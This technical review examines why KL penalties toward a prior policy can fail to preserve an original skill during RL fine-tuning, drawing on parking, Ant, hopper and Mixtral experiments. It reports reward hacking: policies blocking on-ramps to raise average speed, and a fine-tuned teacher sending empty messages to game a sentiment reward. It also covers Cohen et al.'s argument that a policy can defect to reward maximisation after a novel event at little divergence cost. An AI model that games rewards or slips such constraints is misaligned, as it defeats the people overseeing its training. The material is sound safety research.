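For small λ, the loss is about 4.5λ² percentage points, so it is only about 0.045 points at λ = 0.1, and doubling λ roughly quadruples it. As the third action becomes more likely than the first, most failures come with a high add-on reward, and the covariance turns negative. At λ = 3, more than half of all attempts fail. At the same λ, the car with headlights had moved slightly further from its prior (1.00 nats) with no loss in task performance.

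Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which further optimisation lowers the true reward. Soft best-of-n draws several responses and picks one with a probability that rises with its score. For this method, they find that the threshold is where the covariance reaches zero. In the three-action example, the covariance starts at zero and then turns negative, so the threshold is the prior itself.

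As in the two-step example, the penalised policy is the right one for a particular full task. If the prior is soft-optimal at α = 1, success is worth ln 18, or about 2.89, points more than failure. The third action earns 3 points from the add-on reward at λ = 3, so it is slightly better overall. The two tasks conflict here even though their rewards are uncorrelated.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows the same gap between independence and weaker conditions. It studies a learned reward equal to true utility plus an error. It proves that selecting outcomes with ever higher learned reward raises average utility without limit if utility has no upper bound, the error is independent of utility, and extreme errors are rare enough. It then gives a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of utility but is present only when utility lies between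 −1 and 1. The highest learned rewards then come from errors, and average utility tends to zero as selection gets stricter. In the three-action example, the add-on reward likewise averages zero among both successes and failures.

### Correlation can change during training

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how optimising a proxy reward affects its correlation with the true reward in four realistic environments and a small gridworld. In their traffic simulation, average speed correlates with shorter journeys under a model of human driving. A policy trained on average speed alone made autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved quickly while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. In all five environments, the correlation was positive under the base policy but broke down during training without a penalty, and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

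The true reward can suffer even while the correlation remains high. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation over 30 episodes for each policy and found that it was lower after training than early on, but still high in most cases where the true reward had suffered. This may be the same pooling problem as with the bays.

For positively correlated rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. The bound subtracts a penalty based on χ² divergence, which, like KL divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. The required penalty grows as the correlation weakens. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises the effect as keeping the policy close to the reference when the correlation is weak. As the correlation approaches zero, the bound generally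 falls towards minus infinity, so it guarantees nothing for an orthogonal add-on reward.

The choice of χ² matters for the three-action example, though. For a single decision, a χ² penalty changes the prior linearly, to

$$\pi(a)\big(1 + \lambda(r_R(a) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_R])\big)$$

for some λ that depends on the penalty's strength, as long as no probability would become negative. The expected basic reward then changes by exactly λ times the covariance under the prior. Zero correlation therefore protects the basic task completely within this range. The policy can raise the third action from 5% to 10% by lowering the first from 5% to zero, and still succeed 90% of the time. This gives an average add-on reward of 0.10. With the KL penalty, a similar average of 0.11 lowers success to 85.4%.

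### Competition for a shared resource

Wang and colleagues call two rewards orthogonal in a more literal sense. Their simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, gets its basic reward for moving along the x-axis and its add-on reward for moving along the y-axis. They point out that optimising only for y reduces progress along x, as happened with a planner that left log π out of its objective.

The two directions are perpendicular, but the robot uses the same motors to move along both. Suppose its top speed is 1 in any direction. If it turns by an angle θ away from the x-axis, it moves at cos θ along x and sin θ along y. A turn of 10° gains 0.17 along y and loses only 0.015 along x. A turn of 45° gives 0.71 along each axis, a loss of 29% along x, and a turn of 90° stops all progress along x. As with the three actions, the loss is zero to first order and, for small changes, grows with the square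 of the change.

If both directions count equally, 45° is the best heading, because the sum of the speeds along the two axes rises from 1 to 1.41. The 29% loss of speed along the original axis is then part of the best trade-off. A policy that optimises only y would turn 90°.

The Ant's two goals conflict because they share a limit on speed, not because they are perpendicular. A gantry crane with a separate motor for each axis could move at full speed in both directions, so its perpendicular goals don't conflict. In the three-action example, the shared limit is on total probability, so any increase for the third action must come from the other two. In the example of the car with headlights, the two choices are separate, so neither limits the other.

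*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general version of this argument. In its model, a user's utility depends on several attributes of the world, which are constrained by limited resources, and the agent's objective includes only some of them. The paper derives the exact conditions under which optimising such an objective indefinitely makes overall utility arbitrarily low. The result concerns unlimited optimisation, which a KL penalty is supposed to prevent, but it shows how much optimising an objective can damage the attributes it omits.

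### Does orthogonality cause the loss?

Orthogonality removes a correcting signal, though it does not create a conflict by itself, as the headlights and the crane show. Suppose errors in training push the car towards actions that park less well. If the add-on reward had a positive covariance with parking, those actions would usually earn less of that reward too, and later updates would tend to reverse the mistake. With an orthogonal add-on reward, only the penalty can reverse it.

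This makes the explanation by Li and colleagues plausible but incomplete. Residual Q-learning preserved the parking skill with the same prior and the same two rewards, so orthogonality alone can't have caused the failure. Orthogonality meant that the policy could learn about parking only from the prior, and the reward penalty failed to transfer that knowledge.

The line rule's effect on parking also depends on the prior. With residual Q-learning, the rule raised the imitated policy's parking success from 71% to 84%, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the rule keeping the car inside the bay. One reason for the difference may be that a policy that parks 99% of the time has few failures for the add-on reward to correct. For the same spread in add-on reward, the covariance between that reward and success can be at most about a fifth as large for this policy as for one that parks 71%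 of the time.

Li and colleagues suggest adding known parts of the basic task, such as avoiding collisions, to the add-on reward. This restores some of the correcting signal but requires knowing something about the basic reward. In the three-action example, a bonus of 0.77 for success keeps the success rate at 90% even at λ = 3, while the probability of the third action still rises from 5% to 10%.

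## Theory: why a small divergence can go with a failed task

Li and colleagues also attribute the car's failure to the penalty itself, because a policy can be close to the prior in probability and still not park. This explanation holds only if a small KL divergence allows a large drop in the success rate. For a single success rate, we can calculate exactly the largest drop a given divergence allows.

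### What closeness guarantees

Let D be the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole episodes, which is also the expected sum of the divergences at each step. If the prior succeeds with probability p and the new policy with probability p̂, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

This bound holds for any task and any environment, but it is useful only when D is very small. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 percentage points, D must be 0.005 nats or less, which is an average of at most 0.00005 nats per step over 100 steps. Once D reaches 2 nats, the bound allows a change of 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

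The inequality is nearly exact for a prior that succeeds half the time. For a more reliable prior, a sharper bound comes from the divergence between the two success rates:

$$D \ge \hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{p} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}$$

For a prior that parks the car in 99% of attempts, lowering the success rate by 5 percentage points requires a KL divergence of at least 0.059 nats, about twelve times the minimum given by Pinsker's inequality. Failing every time requires at least ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting position, a policy can reach this minimum by reproducing only the prior's failed attempts, in the same proportions. Over 100 steps, that averages 0.046 nats a step. In general, if a behaviour makes up a share q of the prior's episodes, a new policy can show only that behaviour with a divergence of ln(1/q) nats.

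These bounds apply to success rates. Average reward can change much more, because a rare outcome may carry a huge reward or loss. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed (its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially), then some policy can reach any average reward, however high, while staying within any positive limit on divergence, however small. They study learned rewards, where such a policy scores very high but is no more useful than before. The same construction works for losses. Suppose a crash loses a million points and the prior crashes once in a trillion episodes. A policy that crashes once in 100,000 episodes is only 0.00015 nats from the prior and succeeds almost as often, but its average reward is 10 points lower.

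This can't happen with light tails, because Kwa and colleagues show that the change in the average then goes to zero as the divergence does. The two language reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They estimated that replacing 1% of a model's responses with the highest-scoring text from an adversarial search would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only a few hundredths.

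### A hundred steps that must all go right

Suppose a task succeeds only if all 100 of its steps go right. At each step, the prior makes a mistake with probability 0.1% and otherwise chooses uniformly among 50 equally good actions. The table compares four ways of changing this policy.

| Change to the prior | Average divergence per step (nats) | Total (nats) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90% |
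| Reproduce only the prior's failed episodes | 0.024 | 2.4 | 0% |
| Toss a coin between right and wrong at one step | 0.028 | 2.8 | 45% |
| Make mistakes 2% of the time at every step | 0.041 | 4.1 | 13% |
| Always choose the same one of the 50 good actions | 3.9 | 391 | 90% |

Making mistakes 20 times as often adds only 0.041 nats a step, because the divergence is an average over the new policy's actions, and 98% of those are still right. The effect on success is much larger because the chance of a perfect episode is 0.98^100. With the coin toss, the divergence is 2.8 nats at the decisive step and zero at the other 99, so the average over the episode is only 0.028 nats a step.

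Always choosing the same good action does no harm but gives by far the largest divergence, so no threshold on the divergence could allow this change and rule out the other three.

The penalty discourages all four changes in proportion to their divergence, not to the damage they do to the original task. The optimum includes one of them only if it brings enough add-on reward. But if training stops short of the optimum, the remaining divergence could be mostly harmless variation or mostly mistakes, because an orthogonal add-on reward is no higher for one than for the other.

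There is some evidence from language-model training that much of the divergence can be unrelated to performance. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) trained a model for many steps on a fixed batch of its own answers to mathematics problems, with only a weak constraint on divergence. They then trained the original model to imitate the result under a tighter constraint. The second model did at least as well as the first with a much smaller divergence, so they conclude that much of the first model's divergence was unnecessary drift. Tightening the constraint in the first stage had limited the gains without increasing the improvement for a given amount of divergence. They would have preferred to push the model away from a policy whose changes were unrelated to improvement, but they found such a policy hard to define. Their comparison covers performance on the task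 being trained, so it doesn't show how much of the drift damages other abilities.

### When likelihood measures only distance

The examples so far treat the prior's probabilities as a reasonable record of which actions are mistakes. For many control policies, they are not. Such policies often choose actions from a Gaussian distribution. If the prior and the new policy have means μ and μ̂ and the same standard deviation σ, the divergence in a state is

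$$\frac{(\hat\mu-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This KL divergence depends only on how far the mean has moved relative to σ. With σ = 0.05, moving the steering angle by 0.2 gives 8 nats, and moving it by 0.05 gives 0.5. The larger move may be harmless in an empty part of the car park, but the smaller one may drive the car into a pillar when it is entering a bay.

A soft-optimal policy would spread its actions widely in the empty area and narrowly at the bay, because its log-probabilities reflect the consequences of each action. A policy with the same σ everywhere can't do this. Like the epsilon-greedy driver's, its probabilities don't reflect how much a deviation matters. Policies that imitate demonstrations by minimising squared error typically have this limitation, because squared error determines only the mean and someone has to choose σ separately. The choice of σ also sets the strength of the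 penalty. With a tenth of the variance, the same change in steering incurs ten times the penalty.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, tested how the reference policy's variance affects training on simulated locomotion. They fixed the policy's mean function at one that reached 60% of optimal performance, and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in all states. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, which made training unstable and lowered the returns. Below 0.001, the gradients caused arithmetic overflow. The experiment shows that a badly chosen variance can prevent learning. It doesn't show how well an unrewarded skill survives, because the new policies were rewarded for the locomotion task itself.

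### Cloned policies in unfamiliar states

Rudner and colleagues found that letting a neural network learn the variance along with the mean can make the problem worse. They trained such networks to imitate expert demonstrations, for example of a simulated hand opening a door. The predicted variance was fairly small near the demonstrations, as it should be, but fell almost to zero elsewhere, where it should have been larger because there was no training data.

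The training objective explains this. It measures only how well the network fits the demonstrated actions, so it places no direct constraint on the variance in other states. During fine-tuning, the penalty pulls an action a towards the prior's mean with a gradient proportional to

$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

Halving σ makes this pull four times as strong. In states away from the demonstrations, the mean is often a poor action, so the penalty pulls hardest towards the prior where the prior is least reliable. A new policy that takes an unfamiliar route to satisfy the add-on objective would soon reach such states.

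Adding an entropy bonus or a penalty on large network weights did not stop the collapse, and averaging several networks only partly prevented it. Setting a minimum variance keeps the divergence finite but doesn't make the variance rise where the prior is unreliable. All the cloned policies in these experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01.

A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, did work. In the most informative test, on the door task, Rudner and colleagues gave every reference policy the same mean function, which opened the door about 80% of the time, and changed only how the variance was estimated. With variances from neural networks, the fine-tuned policies reached success rates of at most 20% and then deteriorated. With the Gaussian process, they reached nearly 100%. The reference policies all preferred the same actions, so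 the difference must come from the spread around those actions, although this comparison covers only one task. The Gaussian process takes longer to evaluate. With 15,000 data points, a training epoch on a running task took 47 seconds instead of 12.

The Gaussian process helps by weakening the penalty in unfamiliar states, where the policy can then learn from the task reward. The policy can't learn the original task from an orthogonal add-on reward.

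### Similar actions, different states

Even with a reliable prior, a penalty that compares only actions can fail to preserve the original task. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish the divergence between two policies' action probabilities from the divergence between their *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions each policy visits, with later visits discounted. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy trained on it gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

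A simple version has two states. The system starts in the good state and at each step may slip permanently into the bad one. The chance of slipping is 1% under the prior and 2% under the new policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted share of time in the good state falls from 50% to 34%, while the divergence between the two policies' action distributions averages only 0.0013 nats a step.

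Laidlaw and colleagues use the same structure to prove that almost no penalty on action divergence can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For almost any such penalty, they can construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalised proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The average divergence needed for the same shift between states gets smaller as the horizon gets longer.

This is consistent with the bound on success. In the two-state example, the divergence totals about 0.2 nats over the undiscounted episode, which allows the success rate to change by up to 31 percentage points. The average divergence looks negligible because it spreads this small total over a long period, while the bad state reduces the reward throughout.

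Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the two kinds of penalty in practice, reporting the true reward for each at the best penalty strength they found. Higher values are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
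| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |

The action penalty prevented the collapse in all three environments. In pandemic control and glucose monitoring, however, it did not clearly improve on the base policy, whereas the occupancy penalty allowed a large improvement for glucose. These results are only somewhat reassuring about ordinary KL penalties, because choosing the best penalty strength required knowing the true reward, which someone fine-tuning for an add-on objective usually doesn't know. The positively correlated proxies also contained some information about the original task.

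For a language model that only adds tokens to a text, the two KL divergences are equal because the state, which is the text so far, contains every earlier action. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once training involved multi-turn conversation or tool use, because the model then acts in an environment it doesn't fully control. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty on occupancy still has the weakness with heavy-tailed rewards.

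### Penalties toward an imitator

A policy can stay close to a prior that imitates people without staying close to the people themselves, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Training the imitator makes the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator small, and the penalty makes the divergence from the new policy to the imitator small, but neither limits the divergence from the new policy to the demonstrator.

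Suppose a driver never reverses into a wall, but the imitator does so once in 1,000 attempts. The divergence from the driver to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the driver. If the new policy reversed into the wall 20 times as often, its divergence from the imitator would still be only 0.041 nats.

Cohen and colleagues argue that better imitation would not remove the problem. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every program that might describe the demonstrator, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program that fits the demonstrations, another could behave identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximise the reward. Both programs fit the data so far equally well, so the imitator can favour the original only because it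 is shorter. If the variant is Δ bits longer, variants of this kind keep at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.

The new policy can therefore wait for the event and follow the variant from then on, with a total divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. For Δ = 20 the limit is about 14 nats, whether the policy continues for 100 steps or a million. Δ is small if both the reward and the event are simple to describe. More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events still available, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

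Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a policy fine-tuned from it wrote the teacher's side. The reward was how positive another model rated the student's replies. Each conversation of 256 tokens had a fixed limit on total divergence, either 10 or 20 nats. They built this limit into the policy because they couldn't find a suitable penalty coefficient. Either the penalty no longer constrained the policy once it found a high-reward strategy, or the policy never started to learn.

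With 20 nats available, the teacher learned to write nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The first few empty messages accounted for most of the divergence. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages, so continuing added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher sent empty messages less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89% with the 20-nat teacher.

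Making the conversations longer with the same limit on total divergence lowered the divergence per token but didn't make silence rarer, and at 20 nats silence became more common. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence. As a rough check on how human the behaviour was, they note that 10 nats corresponds to about one conversation in 22,000, and they doubt that teachers in the training data kept answering students with silence that often.

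The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch to a simple behaviour and stay there with little KL divergence from the prior policy. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are generally simple, which the theorem also requires, and the theorem's ideal imitator is uncomputable. The experiment had only three runs for each limit, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned too little.

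A KL penalty can also work with an imperfect reward under some conditions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. It clearly fails for the silent teacher, because silence affects both the sentiment score and the quality of the conversation.

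Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead of the penalty. Their "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays within a given divergence of this imitator also stays within that divergence of the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator would never take gets zero probability. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a useful scale, and someone must be available to answer its requests for help.

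Rudner and colleagues' Gaussian process weakens the penalty in unfamiliar states, while the pessimistic imitator does nearly the opposite, strengthening it until the policy stops and asks for help. Weakening the penalty makes sense if the policy can learn from the reward what to do in those states, and strengthening it makes sense if the policy can't. Fine-tuning for an orthogonal add-on objective is closer to the second case.

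### Closeness to the penalised optimum

Closeness to the optimum of the penalised objective has a much more direct meaning than closeness to the prior. Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimum of a single decision, here written π*, and averaging over the new policy's actions gives

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = G(\pi^*) - G(\hat\pi)$$

where G is the expected add-on reward minus β times the divergence from the prior. The divergence from the optimum, multiplied by β, is exactly how much the new policy loses in the penalised objective. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, prove this for language models and note that it is a special case of a result by O'Donoghue (2022). Over several steps, the same argument applies to the sum of the divergences in the states the new policy visits, with the same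 discounting as the objective.

Suppose the 50 equally good actions are the only choices, one of them earns an add-on reward of 8, and β = 1. The optimal policy takes that action 98% of the time.

| Policy | Divergence from the prior (nats) | Divergence from the optimum (nats) | Loss in the penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | 0 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| Always the rewarded action | 3.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
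| Always one of the other actions | 3.91 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The last two policies are equally far from the prior, but one is almost optimal and the other is much worse than no fine-tuning.

If the prior meets the assumptions of the equivalence, a loss in the penalised objective is also a loss in the full task, including its entropy bonus, but the size of that loss doesn't show how much worse the policy does the basic task. In the 100-step example, suppose there is no add-on reward and α = β = 1. The prior is then the optimum, so the policy that makes mistakes 2% of the time loses exactly its divergence of 4.1 points. It makes 1.9 more mistakes per episode, each worth about 6.9 points, which lowers the basic reward by 13.1. Its actions are also more random, which adds 9.0 points in entropy bonuses. The policy that always picks the same good action loses 391 points, all of them entropy bonuses,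 and does the basic task as well as before.

Using this measure also requires knowing the optimum, which is what training is supposed to find. Tang and colleagues suggest an indirect test. For the optimal policy, the quantity

$$r_R(a) - \beta\log\frac{\hat\pi(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

has the same value for every action, so any variation between actions shows that the policy is not yet optimal. They use the variance of this quantity as a training loss, and prove that it is zero only at the optimum as long as the policy and the sampling distribution both give some probability to every action the prior might take. The condition matters. A policy that always chooses one of the 49 unrewarded actions shows no variation in its own samples, although it is 8 points below the optimum. To detect this, one also has to evaluate the policy on actions drawn from the prior.

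## Experiments in simulated control

In simulation, experimenters can hide a known basic reward from the learner, as in the parking task, and then directly measure how well a policy trained with a penalty still performs the original task. Most of the studies below come from an overlapping group of researchers, centred on the University of California, Berkeley, who developed residual Q-learning and compared it with other ways of using the prior.

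### Parking with the update penalty

In *Residual Q-Learning*, Li and colleagues trained the parking prior with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a Q-network and a policy network together. For reference, they also trained a policy directly on both rewards.

| | Parks successfully | Touches no line | Basic reward | Add-on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 99.1% | 57.6% | −7.08 | −1.55 |
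| Update penalty | 84.1% | 70.4% | −7.38 | −0.26 |
| Residual Q-learning | 98.7% | 96.1% | −7.60 | −0.03 |
| Trained on both rewards | 99.3% | 74.2% | −6.81 | −0.38 |

The update penalty lowered parking success by 15 percentage points, while residual Q-learning lowered it by less than half a point. In Li and colleagues' setup, the two methods differ only in whether the value function includes the prior's later log-probabilities, so the update penalty loses parking skill because its value function leaves out future parking.

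In one example from the paper, the car under the update penalty gets stuck and never reaches the bay. We would expect this from a Q-function calculated as if the car will only avoid lines from now on, because lines are easiest to avoid outside the bay.

Measured by the basic reward, however, the update penalty kept slightly more of the original task than residual Q-learning (−7.38 against −7.60). A car can score well on this measure without ever parking if it quickly gets close to the target and then stops just short. Adding the two rewards with equal weight, as the settings for this prior imply, gives −7.64 for the update penalty and −7.63 for residual Q-learning, so the two methods are practically tied on the full task. The policy trained on both rewards does better, at −7.19.

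The result for the imitated prior is similar. Li and colleagues trained it with GAIL, which adjusts a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrations. Parking success was 69% with the update penalty, close to the prior's 71%, while residual Q-learning raised it to 84%. But the update penalty again had the better basic reward (−7.63 against −7.93), and its total was slightly better.

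The update penalty did no visible harm on an easier task, in which a car has to climb out of a valley using little energy and the add-on reward discourages pushing backwards. The car reached the top in every episode with both the update penalty and residual Q-learning. The prior pushed backwards 42.3 times per episode on average, compared with 39.5 under the update penalty and 37.9 with residual Q-learning.

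### Why the reward penalty never parked the car

With the reward penalty, parking success stayed close to zero in four runs with different random seeds. Li and colleagues attribute this to the orthogonal rewards and the gap between closeness and success, but another result in the same paper suggests that neither is the main reason.

The likelihood reward failed in the same way. In theory, it has the same optimal policy as residual Q-learning, which did park the car. If residual Q-learning came reasonably close to that optimum, then the optimal policy can park, and the problem must be that training did not find it. The reward penalty also puts log π inside the reward, so the difficulty of learning a Q-function for such a reward could explain both failures.

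The policy's initialisation also matters. A copy of the prior would have parked in about 99% of attempts at first, so a success rate near zero throughout training almost certainly means that the penalised policy did not start as a copy. If so, it had no parking skill to lose, and the experiment tests whether a reward penalty can transfer a skill to an untrained policy, which is much harder than protecting a skill that the policy already has.

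For the first 100,000 training steps of residual Q-learning in the parking task, Li and colleagues multiplied ω′ by ten so that the new policy would learn to copy the prior. They found that this warm-up sped up early exploration and made training more stable. They describe it only for residual Q-learning and do not report whether the reward penalty or the likelihood reward had one. If those two methods had no warm-up, the comparison would confound the objective with the way training began.

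The strength of the penalty is also unknown, because the paper gives ω′ = 0.0097 for residual Q-learning but no value for β, and reports no sweep over it. If β was also 0.0097, avoiding the 1.55 points that the prior loses per episode by touching lines would offset the penalty on 160 nats of divergence, while a policy that fails every time could in theory diverge by as little as 4.7 nats. If β was much larger, log π would have dominated the reward and made the Q-function even harder to learn. Soft actor-critic also adjusts the weight of its own entropy bonus during training, which makes the policy's actual objective harder to determine.

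Li and colleagues also don't report the failed policies' divergence from the prior. To support their claim that a policy can be close to the prior and still not park, they would need to show that a policy that failed had a small measured divergence. A policy that never learned to drive like the prior was probably far from it.

Later work by the same group shows how much training length can matter. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang and colleagues trained the soft actor-critic version of residual Q-learning on the Ant, whose two rewards are for moving along the x- and y-axes. The policy's basic reward was −1,178 after 200,000 steps and 5,710 after 4 million, compared with 6,177 for the prior. The objective was the same both times, so anyone who stopped at 200,000 steps would have wrongly concluded that it destroys the original task.

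Learning difficulty is therefore the best-supported explanation for the parking failure, though a badly chosen β could also have contributed. Orthogonality probably made the failure harder to correct, because avoiding lines never rewarded the car for getting into the bay. Training again with the add-on reward set to zero and only the reward penalty in place would separate these explanations, because the optimum is then the prior itself for any β. If the car still didn't park, neither a conflict nor a lack of connection between the two rewards could be the reason.

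### Three robots that start as copies of the prior

*Residual Policy Gradient* comes closer to testing whether a penalty protects an existing skill. Its policies start as copies of the prior and train for 5 million steps with PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The value network starts from scratch, so it trains alone for the first 5% of the steps, which makes bad value estimates less likely to damage the policy early on.

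The simulated cheetah has to run while keeping the angle of a hind leg small, the hopper has to move forward while jumping higher, and the ant again has to move along both axes. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning: on the add-on reward alone, with a KL penalty whose coefficient equals the prior's temperature, and with separate weights on log π and entropy. In each cell below, the first number is the basic reward and the second is the sum of the basic and add-on rewards.

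| | Cheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5,897 / 5,357 | 3,689 / 5,134 | 4,581 / 4,875 |
| No penalty | −1,150 / −1,314 | 2,224 / 3,715 | 726 / 4,341 |
| KL penalty | 5,776 / 5,419 | 2,400 / 3,864 | 369 / 4,019 |
| Separate weights | 5,845 / 5,488 | 2,952 / 4,401 | 1,341 / 5,568 |
| Trained on both rewards | 6,011 / 5,556 | 3,669 / 5,143 | 3,543 / 6,185 |

The penalty worked on the cheetah, which stopped running forward without it. With the penalty, the robot kept 98% of its basic reward and reduced the leg angle by a third, and its total reward rose above the prior policy's.

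On the Ant, the KL penalty failed almost completely. The robot kept 8% of its basic reward, less than with no penalty. Even the best trade-off loses some basic reward, because the robot uses the same motors for both directions, but the policy trained on both rewards kept 77%. The penalised policy also had a lower total reward than the prior, so any gain on the new task did not make up for the loss on the original one.

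The coefficients explain much of the difference. For each robot, we can compare the add-on reward gained under the KL penalty with how heavily divergence is penalized. The calculation below assumes 1,000-step episodes, which fits the reported speeds and heights.

| | Cheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | 0.135 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Gain in add-on reward per step | 0.182 | 0.020 | 3.36 |
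| Divergence this gain would pay for (nats per step) | 1.35 | 20 | 33,600 |
| Basic reward lost | 2% | 35% | 92% |

The penalty had practically no effect on the Ant. Its policy could move almost arbitrarily far from the prior at every step, and the gain in new reward would still exceed the penalty. Robots whose gains could offset more divergence also lost more basic reward, but three robots with different tasks can't establish a general pattern.

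In theory, the Ant's KL coefficient should have been exactly right because it matches the prior's temperature. At such a low temperature, the prior should make bad actions so improbable that even a tiny coefficient protects the basic task. But under the KL penalty, the Ant lost about 4.2 points of basic reward per step. If the prior had been soft-optimal, the behaviour that caused this loss would have been about 42,000 nats per step less likely than the prior's own behaviour.

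The Ant's prior could hardly represent such a difference. Wang and colleagues used Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation in every state, and the Ant has eight joints. An action 42,000 nats less likely than the most likely one would have to differ from it by about 100 standard deviations in every joint. In practice, log π therefore contained only a small part of what the basic reward would have contributed, and multiplying it by 0.0001 made that part negligible.

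A standard deviation that varies with the state would fit the theory better, but across five seeds it lowered the average basic reward of newly trained policies on all three robots, for example from 4,994 to 2,622 on the cheetah. Wang and colleagues accepted the less informative probabilities to get better performance.

The separate weights allowed more freedom in tuning, but they also pulled the policy more strongly towards the prior. The weight on log π rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 on the Ant and from 0.001 to 0.01 on the hopper, but only from 0.135 to 0.17 on the cheetah, where the two methods nearly tied. Since the paper reports no sweep over the KL coefficient, we can't tell whether the Ant benefited from having separate weights or just from a weight 100 times as large. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 would have been the natural comparison.

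Even with the larger weight, the Ant lost 71% of its basic reward. Under the assumptions of the equivalence, a weight of 0.01 counts the basic task 100 times as much as the new one, so the robot should hardly have turned. But the add-on reward it gained was still enough to offset the KL penalty for moving every joint about ten standard deviations from the prior's choice.

The hopper mainly tests how much harm fine-tuning does, because there was almost nothing to gain. The policy trained on both rewards had a total reward of 5,143, only 9 points above the prior. All three fine-tuning methods lowered the total, and even the best lost 20% of the basic reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a large mismatch between the prior and the theory's assumptions.

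Li and colleagues got a much better result on a similar hopper task with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic. Basic reward rose slightly under the update penalty, from 3,218 to 3,267, and reached 3,429 with residual Q-learning. On the Ant, the update penalty kept 46% of the prior's basic reward and residual Q-learning kept 56%, while the policy trained on both rewards reached 64%. The two papers used different algorithms, priors and coefficients, so their results don't show that the update penalty protects a skill better than the reward penalty.

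*Residual Policy Gradient* also reports results from the best checkpoints across five seeds. Someone who doesn't know the basic reward can't choose checkpoints by total reward, so a typical run in practice could keep less of the original task than these results suggest.

### Planning with the prior's log-probabilities

*Residual-MPPI* avoids most of these training problems by leaving the prior unchanged and planning at run time. At each step, the planner makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the action sequence that the prior would choose over the next few steps. It uses a model of the environment to predict where each copy leads, and scores the copy by its add-on reward plus ω′ log π. It then averages the copies, giving more weight to those with higher scores, carries out the first action of the average, and plans again.

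Wang and colleagues did not include a KL-penalty baseline, but they tested a version of the planner that leaves log π out of the score. This separates the benefit of using the log-probabilities from the benefit of starting with the prior's actions. The table gives the basic reward in four tasks. The swimmer is a jointed robot that moves through fluid by bending, and its add-on reward penalises the angle of its first joint.

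| | Cheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on log π (ω′) | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000002 | 0.01 |
| Prior | 2,450 | 346 | 3,575 | 6,177 |
| Planner without log π | 2,181 | 276 | 3,553 | 5,093 |
| Planner with log π | 2,179 | 276 | 3,548 | 5,985 |
| Trained on both rewards | 2,215 | 2 | 2,935 | 3,100 |

The log-probabilities made a difference only on the Ant, where they raised the share of basic reward kept from 82% to 97%. The two versions tied on the other robots because the weights on log π were so small that the algorithms were almost the same. On those robots, searching only near the prior's actions was enough to preserve most of the original task.

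Preserving the task this way also limits how much the planner can gain from the new one. On the Ant, the planner earned an add-on reward of 862, compared with 4,308 for the policy trained on both rewards. That policy gave up half of the basic reward but had a higher total (7,409 against 6,847), so the planner kept more of the prior's skill than the full task required.

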